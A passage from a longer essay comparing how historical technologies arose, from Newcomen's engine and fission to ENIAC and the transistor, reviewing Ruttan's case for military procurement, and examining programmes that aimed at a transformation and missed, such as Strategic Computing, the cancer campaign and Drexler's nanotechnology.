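The internet is only one case, and an unusual one, because public agencies paid for nearly every step. Seven older technologies make a useful comparison: Newcomen's steam pump, electric power, synthetic ammonia, the aeroplane, nuclear energy, the ENIAC computer and the transistor. The points of comparison are what people were trying to make, who paid, which parts already existed and whether anyone foresaw the wider effects.

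### Four technologies from before 1914

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, wanted to pump water out of mines. His engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so air pressure pushed a piston down and worked the pump. Scientists had studied vacuums and air pressure for decades, and Denis Papin had condensed steam under a piston in the 1690s, though historians don't know how much of this Newcomen knew. Private money paid for the work, and there is no sign that he expected steam to drive factories or ships.

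Those uses needed a more economical engine, which James Watt developed from the 1760s. Ruttan (2006) points out in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that Watt depended on John Wilkinson, who bored cannon and had the only machine in England that could drill cast iron accurately enough. One essential part of the improved engine was therefore a byproduct of making weapons.

Electric power began with undirected research. Hans Christian Ørsted had found in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle, and Michael Faraday wanted to know whether magnetism could produce a current. In 1831 he found that a moving magnet could produce one, an effect most power stations still use. Faraday worked at the Royal Institution in London, which depended largely on its members and lecture audiences for money.

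Nearly fifty years later, Thomas Edison set out to replace gas lighting, and bankers financed a company to do it. Lamps needed a supply of current, so his team also designed generators, cables and meters, although other inventors had already built workable generators. In 1882 he opened a power station in Manhattan. In a lecture on his book, Ruttan noted that electric motors in factories had no measurable effect on productivity until well into the twentieth century. Edison expected to sell power as well as light, so he partly foresaw this use, but his investors had financed him to develop lighting.

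Synthetic ammonia is the earliest of these cases in which somebody named the transformative effect in advance. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat harvests would fall short of demand unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction also runs backwards. Heat speeds it up but favours the backward direction, so a hot mixture contains very little ammonia. Fritz Haber used very high pressure, which favours ammonia, and a catalyst, which makes the reaction fast enough at a lower temperature. He removed the ammonia as it formed and passed the remaining gas over the catalyst again. The German company BASF supported Haber's work, and in 1909 he showed its staff a working apparatus. Carl Bosch then led the effort to build reactors that could withstand the pressure, while a colleague's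 team tested thousands of catalysts to find a cheap one. The first plant opened in 1913.

BASF wanted to sell fertiliser, and fertiliser changed the world's food supply, so the intended use and the transformative use were almost the same. Germany also used BASF's ammonia process to make explosives during the First World War. The case seems to support targeted programmes, but it doesn't show that this one was necessary. Two other methods of capturing nitrogen from the air were already in commercial use before 1913. They used far more energy, so without BASF, fertiliser would probably have been more expensive for a time.

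Wilbur and Orville Wright spent roughly $1,000 from the profits of their bicycle business to get their aeroplane into the air in December 1903. Gliders already existed, and the car industry had produced light petrol engines. The brothers' main contribution was a way to control the machine in flight. A rival with War Department money failed the same month. Ruttan dates the US Army's first purchase from the Wrights to 1907, about four years after their first flight.

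The Wrights are hard to classify because they wanted to solve the problem of flight without a very definite use in mind. Orville recalled in 1917 that they had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. If he remembered correctly, they expected it to change the world but were wrong about how.

### How physicists missed fission for four years

Nuclear energy comes closest to a sudden break, which began with an experiment whose result the researchers could hardly believe. *On the belated discovery of fission*, by Pearson (2015), traces the work back to Rome in 1934, where Enrico Fermi's group was firing neutrons at one element after another. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. In many elements the nucleus absorbed the neutron, which then turned into a proton, and the atom became the next element up. Uranium, with 92 protons, was the heaviest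 element known, and Fermi hoped to make element 93 from it.

The uranium became radioactive, but in a more complicated way than anyone expected. Fermi ruled out all the elements just below uranium and concluded that he had made something heavier. He did not check for much lighter elements, because physicists believed that a neutron could knock out nothing larger than an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. According to the theory of the time, uranium was about 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into two equal parts as to eject an alpha particle.

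They were in fact splitting uranium all along, and Pearson lists several occasions when someone might have noticed:

- In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Fermi knew of her suggestion and didn't act on it.
- Fermi's group ran an experiment that could have detected the fragments, but wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to keep out unwanted alpha particles. The foil stopped the fragments too.
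- Other groups apparently saw the electrical pulses that the fragments produced, and blamed faulty equipment.
- In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, a chemist in Berlin, reported signs of barium, which has only 56 protons. His colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist, told him to throw the results away.

In December 1938 Strassmann and Otto Hahn proved that the substance was barium. Meitner, who was of Jewish origin, had fled to Sweden by then. Hahn wrote to her, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out what was happening:

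1. A neutron enters the uranium nucleus, and its energy sets the nucleus wobbling like a drop of liquid.
2. The forces between neighbouring particles hold the drop together, much as surface tension does. The electrical repulsion between its 92 protons almost cancels them.
3. The drop stretches, narrows in the middle and breaks in two. This releases about 200 million electronvolts, some 20 million times as much energy as one exploding molecule of TNT.
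4. The fragments have more neutrons than they can hold, so a few fly off and can split other nuclei.

Frisch confirmed the energy release in January 1939 with an experiment that, according to Pearson, would have been no harder in 1935. When Frisch explained the idea to Niels Bohr, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!"

Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission through careful research on uranium, so although the result was a surprise, the discovery was not the accident people often call it. The two had no practical goal, so fission came from undirected research and was not a byproduct in the sense used here.

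Leo Szilard had been aiming at nuclear energy all along. In 1933 he thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that absorbs a neutron releases more than one, and he soon applied for a patent. But he didn't know which element would work, and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that a lack of research funds prevented him from searching systematically. A targeted programme funded in 1934 might have found fission years earlier. Fermi was looking for new elements and explained away whatever did not fit, whereas someone looking for spare neutrons might have recognised their importance. Pearson is confident that Szilard would have followed up Noddack's suggestion if he had seen it, but it appeared in a journal that few physicists read.

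Szilard's case also supports the other side. His patent described carbon and beryllium exchanging neutrons with the help of a particle that nobody had observed. He had mentioned uranium and thorium in a draft but removed them. A funding committee would have had sound reasons to turn him down. His goal was correct, but his route to it was mostly wrong, which is the situation Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to represent.

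### From discovery to bomb

Specialists grasped the implications of fission almost at once. Szilard called the news "entirely unexpected" in a letter of 25 January 1939, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*, but he had spent five years thinking about what to do with such a reaction. By that spring, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), one group of physicists already foresaw nuclear weapons and was trying to stop colleagues from publishing work on chain reactions.

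If two neutrons from each fission each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles with every generation. A kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. Since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, about 80 generations would split nearly all of them, which takes about a millionth of a second in a bomb. If, on average, fewer than one neutron per fission splits another nucleus, the reaction dies out. A bomb therefore needs enough of the right material in one place, and a smaller amount cannot make even a small bomb.

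Governments moved more slowly than the physicists. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, more than three years after the discovery. That December, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction. The Army built three new cities around its laboratories and factories and tested a bomb in July 1945. It bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann found barium.

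The project cost about $2 billion at the time. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives estimates of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and reports that 90% went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. Relatively little therefore went on research. The project funded several ways of producing the material at once, because nobody knew which would succeed. In 1944 the engineers learned that plutonium from their reactors released too many stray neutrons for the simpler of their two bomb designs, so they shifted most of their effort to a harder one.

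The atomic bomb programme couldn't have started before 1939, because there was nothing yet to develop. Once fission was known, a bomb in practice needed a dedicated programme. A uranium separation plant is enormously expensive and has no use when half built. No business would have built one in the 1940s to see what might come of it, and every country that has made a nuclear weapon has done so through a state project. Of the seven cases, the bomb gives the strongest support for the necessity claim. That support applies to technologies that need a very large investment before they do anything, whereas most of the other technologies worked at a small scale, though badly.

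The timing is less certain. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, but both knew by then that a bomb would work, and Soviet spies had obtained American designs. Without a war, the first bomb might have come a decade later. A different country might also have built it at about the same time if Fermi had recognised fission in 1934.

### How sudden the break was

In 1940, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* by Grace (2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. AI Impacts found that the jump from 1940 to 1945 equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the rate explosives had improved since gunpowder. Different assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

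The break almost disappears when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that making one more bomb in 1946 cost $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by then raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. These figures rest on thin evidence, including an officer's remark about what a bomb had cost, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing cities during the war, even including the Manhattan Project, and about a tenth as much by 1950.

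The trend in explosive power by weight would have given no warning of nuclear weapons, whereas the cost of a given amount of explosive power might have shown nothing unusual for several years. Nuclear weapons also did not have a singularity-like effect. They changed war and diplomacy very quickly, but a bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb, and economic growth did not accelerate sharply.

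Grace cautions that people who use this history as an analogy for AI usually have in mind the way a single pile of uranium goes from inert to violently reactive when someone adds a little more. That is separate from the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945, which AI Impacts attributes mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

### ENIAC and the transistor

The US Army paid for ENIAC, America's first electronic digital computer, to calculate tables that gunners used to aim. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built it at the University of Pennsylvania for just under $500,000. Mauchly had been interested in weather forecasting. John Atanasoff at Iowa State University had already demonstrated a smaller electronic calculating machine, and ENIAC's vacuum tubes came from the radio and telephone industries. The vacuum tube was itself based on the odd effect that Edison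 had seen in a light bulb but did not pursue.

ENIAC was finished too late for the war, and its first job, according to the National Research Council, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Mauchly and Eckert thought computers had a commercial future and started a company in 1946. Remington Rand bought the company but showed little enthusiasm for commercial machines. Over the next fifteen years, the government supplied about three-quarters of the money for American computing.

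Aims could shift within a single project. In 1944 the Navy asked for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and Jay Forrester of MIT planned to build it for $875,000 in two years. He decided that the simulator needed a fast digital computer, and then that the computer was more interesting to build. By 1947 his estimate for the computer alone was almost $3 million. The machine, called Whirlwind, led to the SAGE air-defence system. Forrester also developed magnetic-core memory because existing memory was too slow and unreliable, and it became standard in computers.

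The transistor came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The company knew that vacuum tubes were bulky, hot and unreliable, and after the Second World War it set up a group under William Shockley to study solid materials that might lead to better components. Shockley designed an amplifier that didn't work. His colleagues John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in December 1947 while trying to understand why it had failed. They could use very pure germanium because wartime radar had needed it.

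Bell wanted a better telephone component and got one, although not the one Shockley had designed. The goal was broad enough for Bardeen and Brattain to stop building amplifiers for a while and study the material's surface, which turned out to be the reason Shockley's design didn't work.

### The same questions put to each case

| Step | Immediate aim | Money | Parts already available | Wider effect foreseen? | Origin |
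|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Draining mines | Private | Knowledge of vacuums, earlier steam pumps | No sign of it | Narrower use |
| Faraday's induction, 1831 | Understanding magnetism | Royal Institution | Ørsted's discovery | Hardly | Undirected research |
| Edison's system, 1882 | Replacing gas light | Private investors | Generators, experimental lamps | Partly | Narrower use |
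| Haber-Bosch, 1909–13 | Fertiliser | BASF | New theory of chemical equilibrium | Yes, by Crookes | Close to the transformative effect itself |
| Wrights' aeroplane, 1903 | Controlled flight | About $1,000 of their own | Gliders, petrol engines | Wrongly | Narrower use, for want of a better label |
| Fission, 1938 | Identifying what uranium turned into | Research institutes | Neutron sources | No, except for Szilard's chain reaction | Undirected research |
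| Atomic bomb, 1945 | A decisive weapon | About $2 billion from the US government | Fission | Yes, by physicists in 1939 | Transformative effect itself, in war |
| ENIAC, 1945 | Aiming guns | Just under $500,000 from the US Army | Vacuum tubes | Partly, by its builders | Narrower use |
| Transistor, 1947 | Telephone components | AT&T | Pure germanium from radar work | Partly | Narrower use |

The sums in the third column range from $1,000 to $2 billion, which is evidence against the view that transformative technologies need a big budget. But the sums are not directly comparable. The smaller ones cover only inventions, so the Wrights' $1,000 excludes the cost of setting up an airline, while the largest includes factories.

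None of the nine steps was a pure byproduct, although the fourth column lists many byproducts. Wilkinson's boring machine, car engines, radio tubes and germanium from radar work all came out of other work, and people with a definite purpose then used them. Describing the transistor as a byproduct of radar, or the aeroplane as a spin-off from bicycles, is accurate only for their parts.

The bomb is a clear case of a targeted programme developing an unplanned discovery. Electric power follows the same pattern, but about fifty years separate Faraday from Edison's power station. Steam fits loosely, if the science of vacuums did influence Newcomen. The surprise that led to the transistor happened inside an existing programme, so no other programme had to take it over. Ammonia fits badly, because Haber knew what he was trying to make. The Wrights and the builders of ENIAC relied on no single discovery.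 The pattern is therefore common, but it holds clearly in only two of the seven cases.

Three things seem to have made the handover so quick for fission: physicists already understood enough about the energy of nuclei to see what the discovery meant, at least one of them had been waiting for it, and a war gave governments a reason to pay before anyone could be sure the bomb would work. Faraday's discovery had none of these advantages, and engineers needed decades to build good generators and find customers for the current. A funder who wants to shorten the gap can address the second condition by supporting people who know what they would do with a discovery if somebody made it.

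### Ruttan's case for military procurement

Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thought economists had overlooked how much the military contributed to these technologies. He had missed it himself in a long textbook on technology, and he was somewhat reluctant to take up the subject. His 2006 book covers six technologies: interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space technology.

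His argument depends less on research grants than on procurement, the buying of finished products. A new technology is usually too expensive for ordinary customers, but an army that cares more about performance than price will buy it anyway. Manufacturers learn from each batch, and their costs fall until civilians can afford the technology too.

Semiconductors are Ruttan's best example of military support for a new technology. As late as 1960, military and related buyers accounted for almost 80% of sales, and the Army had helped pay for factories. In the 1950s Boeing doubted that it would sell enough jet airliners to cover the cost of developing one. An Air Force order for tanker aircraft solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. Most nuclear power stations in the United States use a type of reactor that the Navy chose for submarines. Ruttan thought this choice had locked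 the industry into a design that later proved uneconomic.

The book's conclusion is mostly about speed, although its title suggests a claim about necessity. Ruttan argues that commercial development of all six technologies would have been "substantially delayed" without military spending, but nuclear power is the only one he doubts would have been developed at all. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, quoted in Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, cites him for the stronger view that large, long-term government investment has been behind almost every general-purpose technology of the last century. Ruttan (2008) later moved toward that view, inferring from economic theory that sustained growth requires public investment in such technologies.

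In an appendix, Ruttan tried to estimate the delay by imagining that neither the Second World War nor the Cold War had affected technology. In his timeline, Atanasoff's machine and the transistor keep their real dates, but the first commercial computer arrives in 1960 instead of the early 1950s, and the integrated circuit in 1968 instead of 1958. Ruttan admitted that the dates were subjective, and one looks wrong. He assumes that no product with transistors would have been sold until 1965, but hearing aids used them by 1953 and pocket radios by 1954. Some delay is plausible, because military money had helped Bell and others learn to make transistors by then. But twelve years seems too long, since people who are hard of hearing had an obvious reason to want a smaller device.

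By Ruttan's account, the military brought forward the factories, the cheap components and the commercial machines, but did not change the dates of the inventions, which would have appeared anyway. Bush had said something similar about medicine.

### The replies

The fullest reply is a review by the economist Jurgen Brauer (2007), also called *Is war necessary for economic growth?* It argues that civilians usually developed technologies before soldiers took an interest in them. Dutch shipbuilders kept stocks of interchangeable parts in the seventeenth century, long before American armouries did. German airships had flown thousands of kilometres before the German military wanted them, and had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914. An Army team launched the first American satellite in January 1958 on a rocket derived from a missile, but Vanguard, whose design came from weather research, reached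 orbit only six weeks later.

These examples are evidence against the idea that the military was necessary, but Ruttan mostly didn't hold that view. They are weaker evidence against his claim about delay. Vanguard is also an awkward example of a civilian alternative, since a Navy laboratory ran it.

Brauer's better point is that Ruttan follows each technology as it developed and never asks what the same engineers would otherwise have done. Military projects hired people whom universities and companies also wanted, and kept some of their results secret. Brauer suggests that war may have turned aviation away from airships, which were easy targets but might have served passengers well. This example is weak, because airships were slow and most were filled with flammable hydrogen. The general objection still holds, because an estimate of how long a technology would have been delayed without military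 projects will always be too long if it counts what those projects contributed but not what they displaced.

The economic historian Robert Higgs, in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, objects that Ruttan appears to have picked the six technologies because he already knew that government had been important in them. Higgs also complains that the book never works out whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Ruttan conceded much of this. He called the technologies "inordinately expensive" and said he was not recommending military spending as an efficient way to help industry.

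Ruttan's own work contains the most damaging counterexample, electric power. He describes its early development as entirely private and credits the industry with nearly half of American productivity growth from the early 1920s to the late 1950s. So by his account, the most important general-purpose technology of that period did not need the military. Ammonia did not need the military either, at least until 1914.

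The figures for technologies that did have military support are less reliable than they look. Ruttan writes that by 1953 the Army was funding about half of transistor development at Bell. The National Research Council says the Defense Department supported about a quarter of Bell's transistor research during the 1950s. Both could be true, since development costs more than research and the periods differ, but they could give readers rather different impressions of the military's share of the funding.

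Some evidence from outside the case histories supports Ruttan. ITIF's *Guns and Butter* (2014) summarises a study by Mirko Draca, which found that a dollar of defence sales was associated with twice as many patents as a dollar of civilian sales. This fits the idea that military customers ask for products that are harder to develop. However, most patents cover small improvements, so the finding is weak evidence about general-purpose technologies.

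On balance, Ruttan is persuasive about the step from a working device to a cheap one, especially for jet aircraft and semiconductors, but less persuasive about earlier steps. His forecasts show how hard it is to predict the future from such histories. He expected fifty years of "endless novelty" without revolutions, because he thought defence spending was unlikely to produce new general-purpose technologies in the following decades and private companies could not be relied on to do so. He admitted that in the mid-1970s he would have seen little commercial promise in government-funded research on AI. Private companies have since paid for most of the development of large AI models, though they built on that research.

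### What seven famous cases leave open

Ruttan and his critics often start the same history at different dates, and the choice of date changes whether a technology seems to come from targeted research, as it did for Gorilla Glass. A history of flight that starts in 1903 is about the Wright brothers and their savings, while one that starts with the Boeing 707 is about the Air Force. Nuclear power is the result of undirected research if the history starts with the discovery of fission in Berlin in 1938, of a targeted programme if it starts with the Manhattan Project in 1942, and nearly a byproduct if it starts with the Navy's submarine. All three accounts can be accurate. Starting early tends to give science more of the credit, because there is always an older discovery behind an invention, and starting late tends to give more to whoever paid for the factories.

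Labelling each step separately, as the table does, removes some of this problem, but it gives no rule for how far back to go. Adding Ørsted or the inventors of the petrol engine to the table would have changed the count of origins.

These cases are all famous successes, so the comparison is subject to selection bias. They can show that a given route is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

Seven cases is a very small sample. If ammonia and the bomb count as the two in which somebody aimed at the transformative effect, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 71%, even assuming the seven were a random sample. They are neither random nor independent. The bomb project supplied ENIAC's first job, weapons laboratories bought many of the early computers, and the transistor made later computers practical. The Second World War and its aftermath affected at least three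 of the seven, so they may reflect that period more than technology in general. Mowery (2010), in *Military R&D and Innovation*, observes that the ways armed forces influence innovation have changed a great deal over time.

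## Programmes that aimed at a transformation and missed

The atomic bomb and synthetic ammonia show that people can aim at a transformative technology and get it. But lists of famous inventions leave out the programmes that had equally large goals and fell short. Japan's Fifth Generation project, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and the American campaign against cancer all missed the goals their backers announced. Molecular nanotechnology differs because its advocates asked for a programme and didn't get one. These disappointments are famous too, so they can't show how often large programmes fail, but they help explain why.

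### Two programmes for intelligent machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, planned to last ten years, in 1982. According to Shapiro (1992), who evaluated the project at its end, the ultimate goal was to build complete systems, both hardware and software, for the major computer applications of the next decade. The planners expected those applications to involve reasoning with knowledge. They also hoped to refute the charge that Japan only exploited other countries' research.

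The Fifth Generation Computer Project relied on logic programming. A programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "Anna is Ben's parent" and "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows. Engineers built special computers that could draw many such inferences at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

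The machines built in Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project worked, and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains in speed from parallel processing. But by 1992 the computer industry had turned instead to cheap general-purpose machines. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part of the project was the original plan, because it brought Japan's experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future.

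Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. This may be fair to the researchers, but it is harder to reconcile with the promise of systems for the next decade's major applications.

The Japanese project alarmed the US Congress, which helped DARPA get money for its own programme. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to surprises by themselves. *Strategic Computing* (1983) gives the example of a radar that could track almost any aircraft. An enemy with the same radar sent in planes in groups of four, which split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all, and programmers needed several days to correct it. DARPA asked for about $600 million for the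 programme's first five years.

Robert Kahn, who had helped design TCP/IP and now ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make new kinds of computer possible, which would run AI software for vision, speech and expert reasoning. Three military applications were at the top: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

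Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reports that DARPA spent just over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993. Managers tried at least eight schemes for making the parts fit together, and none lasted. DARPA turned to building faster computers for scientific calculation, and the programme ended largely unnoticed on 30 June 1993, without producing the machine intelligence it had promised.

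Some parts of the programme did well. By late 1989 the Sphinx program could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy. Another program, DART, helped the US Army plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990. Roland and Shiman report the claim that DART's contribution to the war repaid everything the programme spent on AI. But researchers never managed to combine the techniques for expert reasoning in one general program. Computer vision also fell short, so DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle.

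Roland and Shiman compare Strategic Computing with Apollo. The Moon rocket and spacecraft had millions of parts, but engineers either had those parts or knew roughly how to make them, so the main task was fitting them together. Strategic Computing planned to connect parts that nobody had invented. Their judgement is worth taking seriously because they had good access to the programme's veterans and little reason to please DARPA, which commissioned their history and then withdrew its support. However, they never saw all the files.

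The programme drew other criticisms. The National Research Council reports that nearly half the money went directly to industry, and that some AI researchers came to regard the 1980s as "years of distraction" because the emphasis on demonstrations had tied them to overly concrete promises. Bowen's review of the history, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee was developing the Web in the same period with almost no money. But the Web depended on a network that DARPA and the National Science Foundation had spent years building, so its true cost was much higher.

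Japan kept to one method for a decade and produced machines that few people wanted, while DARPA changed course repeatedly and produced fast computers instead of intelligent ones. Since persistence and flexibility both failed, poor management is probably not the main explanation. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the goals were premature, and later events support this. Neither programme had a good way for machines to learn from large amounts of data, which is how deep learning eventually succeeded. Interest in neural networks did reach Strategic Computing in the late 1980s, but it faded before the programme ended.

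### The campaign against cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer, and compared the effort with splitting the atom and landing on the Moon. Congress had already resolved that the United States should conquer the disease by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. The National Cancer Act followed that December. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget has since grown from about $230 million to more than $7 billion, and the institute has spent well over $100 billion.

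The campaign that began in 1971 did not conquer cancer by 1976. The age-adjusted death rate rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971 to 215 in 1991, then fell to about 142 in 2023, 34% below the peak and 29% below the 1971 level. The American Cancer Society estimates that the fall since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million deaths. Annual cancer deaths still rose from about 330,000 in 1970 to 613,000 in 2023, because the population grew and aged.

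The campaign was responsible for only part of the improvement. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2024 that prevention and screening accounted for about 80% of the deaths avoided from five common cancers since 1975, mostly because people smoked less. Doctors had known for years before 1971 that smoking caused lung cancer. But treatment has improved greatly for some cancers, including childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer.

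The biologist Sol Spiegelman said at the time that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He was largely right, because biologists did not yet know which genes drive cancer. The institute spent heavily on searching for viruses that cause human cancers, but viruses cause only a minority of them. Still, in 1976 researchers studying a chicken tumour virus found that its cancer gene had come from normal cells. That discovery directed researchers' attention to mutations in people's own genes, and some modern drugs block the proteins that such genes produce. Work on tumour viruses also prepared laboratories to identify HIV in the 1980s.

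The cancer campaign therefore found some of what it had lacked, partly because it funded basic biology as well as tests of treatments. This took much longer than its backers had promised, and it led to a gradual decline in deaths rather than a cure.

### Drexler's molecular factories

Nanotechnology is the closest of these cases to a singularity. K. Eric Drexler, who later proposed the AI services model, popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at exactly the right places.

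His early account featured tiny "assemblers", but he later concentrated on factories about the size of a desktop, which would work as follows:

1. Molecule-sized devices pick up simple raw materials made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen.
2. Conveyors carry the molecules to positioning devices.
3. A positioning device brings each molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it forms a bond. To add carbon, for example, the device might push a reactive molecule into place, twist it by 90 degrees to break one of the bonds holding it to the tool, and pull away to break the other.
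4. Larger devices join the small pieces into bigger ones until they have made a finished object, which could be another factory.

Drexler expected such factories to be fast, because parts a million times smaller can move back and forth a million times as often. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the performance he calculated in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). A factory would make a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds (under three hours), and a set of factories could double itself in the same time. At that rate, with enough materials and energy, one kilogram of machinery would become about a thousand tonnes after 20 doublings, or 2.3 days.

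This would be a singularity-like change in production. It would not automatically speed up invention, because a factory that copies itself does not make better factories. Drexler also calculated that his methods would produce extremely powerful computers, which might speed up design.

### The dispute with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, said that Drexler's book had started his interest in nanotechnology, but he came to think assemblers were impossible. He was also a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology funding and worried that frightening stories about self-copying machines would turn the public against it.

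In 2001 Smalley argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit in the available space, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of letters in which the two men argued it out:

- Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to one another, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery) do.
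- Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology.
- Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Holding molecules in the right position would do much of an enzyme's work, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away.
- Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "a very, very short list".

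Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's last point is much stronger. A factory needs a whole set of reactions that almost never go wrong, and Drexler had calculations for some of them but few experiments. Neither his calculations nor Smalley's general remarks about chemistry could prove whether enough such reactions existed. Open Philanthropy later interviewed researchers on several sides, and none suggested that the letters had settled the question.

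Drexler also said explicitly that a targeted programme was necessary. He wrote that molecular manufacturing "cannot be achieved by a collection of uncoordinated science projects", because engineers must design the parts to work together. He called for an independent scientific review, followed by a systems engineering programme.

### How chemistry and materials got the money

President Clinton's administration established the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. Federal spending under it grew from almost $500 million in 2001 to almost $1.5 billion in 2009. The initiative was less like the programme Drexler wanted than it looks, because it did not hand out grants itself. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), it coordinated the nanotechnology research of existing agencies. Those agencies already had their own aims and communities of chemists, physicists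 and materials scientists.

The official definition covered research on things between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. It did not require anyone to build a machine, so better coatings and catalysts could qualify. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil, who had helped create the initiative in Clinton's White House, presented its funding as part of an effort to reverse cuts in the physical sciences and engineering. That was a reasonable goal, but it favoured spreading the money widely.

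Drexler (2004), in an article also called *Nanotechnology*, complained that the broad definition of nanotechnology had let specialists attach the excitement about building things atom by atom to unrelated work. He thought they then played down the original idea for fear that its dangers would worry the public. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to him, argued that politicians believed they were investing in molecular manufacturing rather than stain-resistant trousers. If so, the idea of molecular manufacturing helped raise money for other research.

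The law Congress passed in 2003 gives some support to this account. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler and was its president, told Nanotechnology Now that an earlier version had called for a study of their goal and that "entrenched interests" had removed that provision. The final law called for a one-time study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. Peterson was not neutral about the motives, but the change of subject is clear from the wording.

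### What the 2006 review concluded

The National Research Council committee that did the study also chose to look at molecular manufacturing. It found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices such as medical sensors. Complicated products are harder because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If one join in a thousand went wrong, about 90% of objects with 100 joins would be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 objects with 10,000 joins would be. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by checking and sorting parts along the way.

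The committee was undecided about Drexler's factories. It said his arguments used accepted science, and it identified no specific error in his calculations. Experimenters had managed a few of the steps, such as placing single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But these experiments were slow and difficult, and many of the main ideas had not been demonstrated. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such factories, or the best line of research towards them.

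The committee compared Drexler's work with two other pieces of visionary engineering. One was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which came 54 years before the first satellite. The other was the space elevator, a cable reaching into orbit, which still needs a material that nobody can make in useful lengths. A theoretical design that breaks no physical law may eventually be built, as space rockets were, or may remain unbuilt, as the space elevator has.

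The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theoretical models. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute called the committee's assessment of self-assembly and molecular manufacturing the most important part of the review and interpreted it as a call for experiments. But a later article in The New Atlantis reported that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of research, including the experiments the committee had recommended.

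### A missing programme or an impossible goal?

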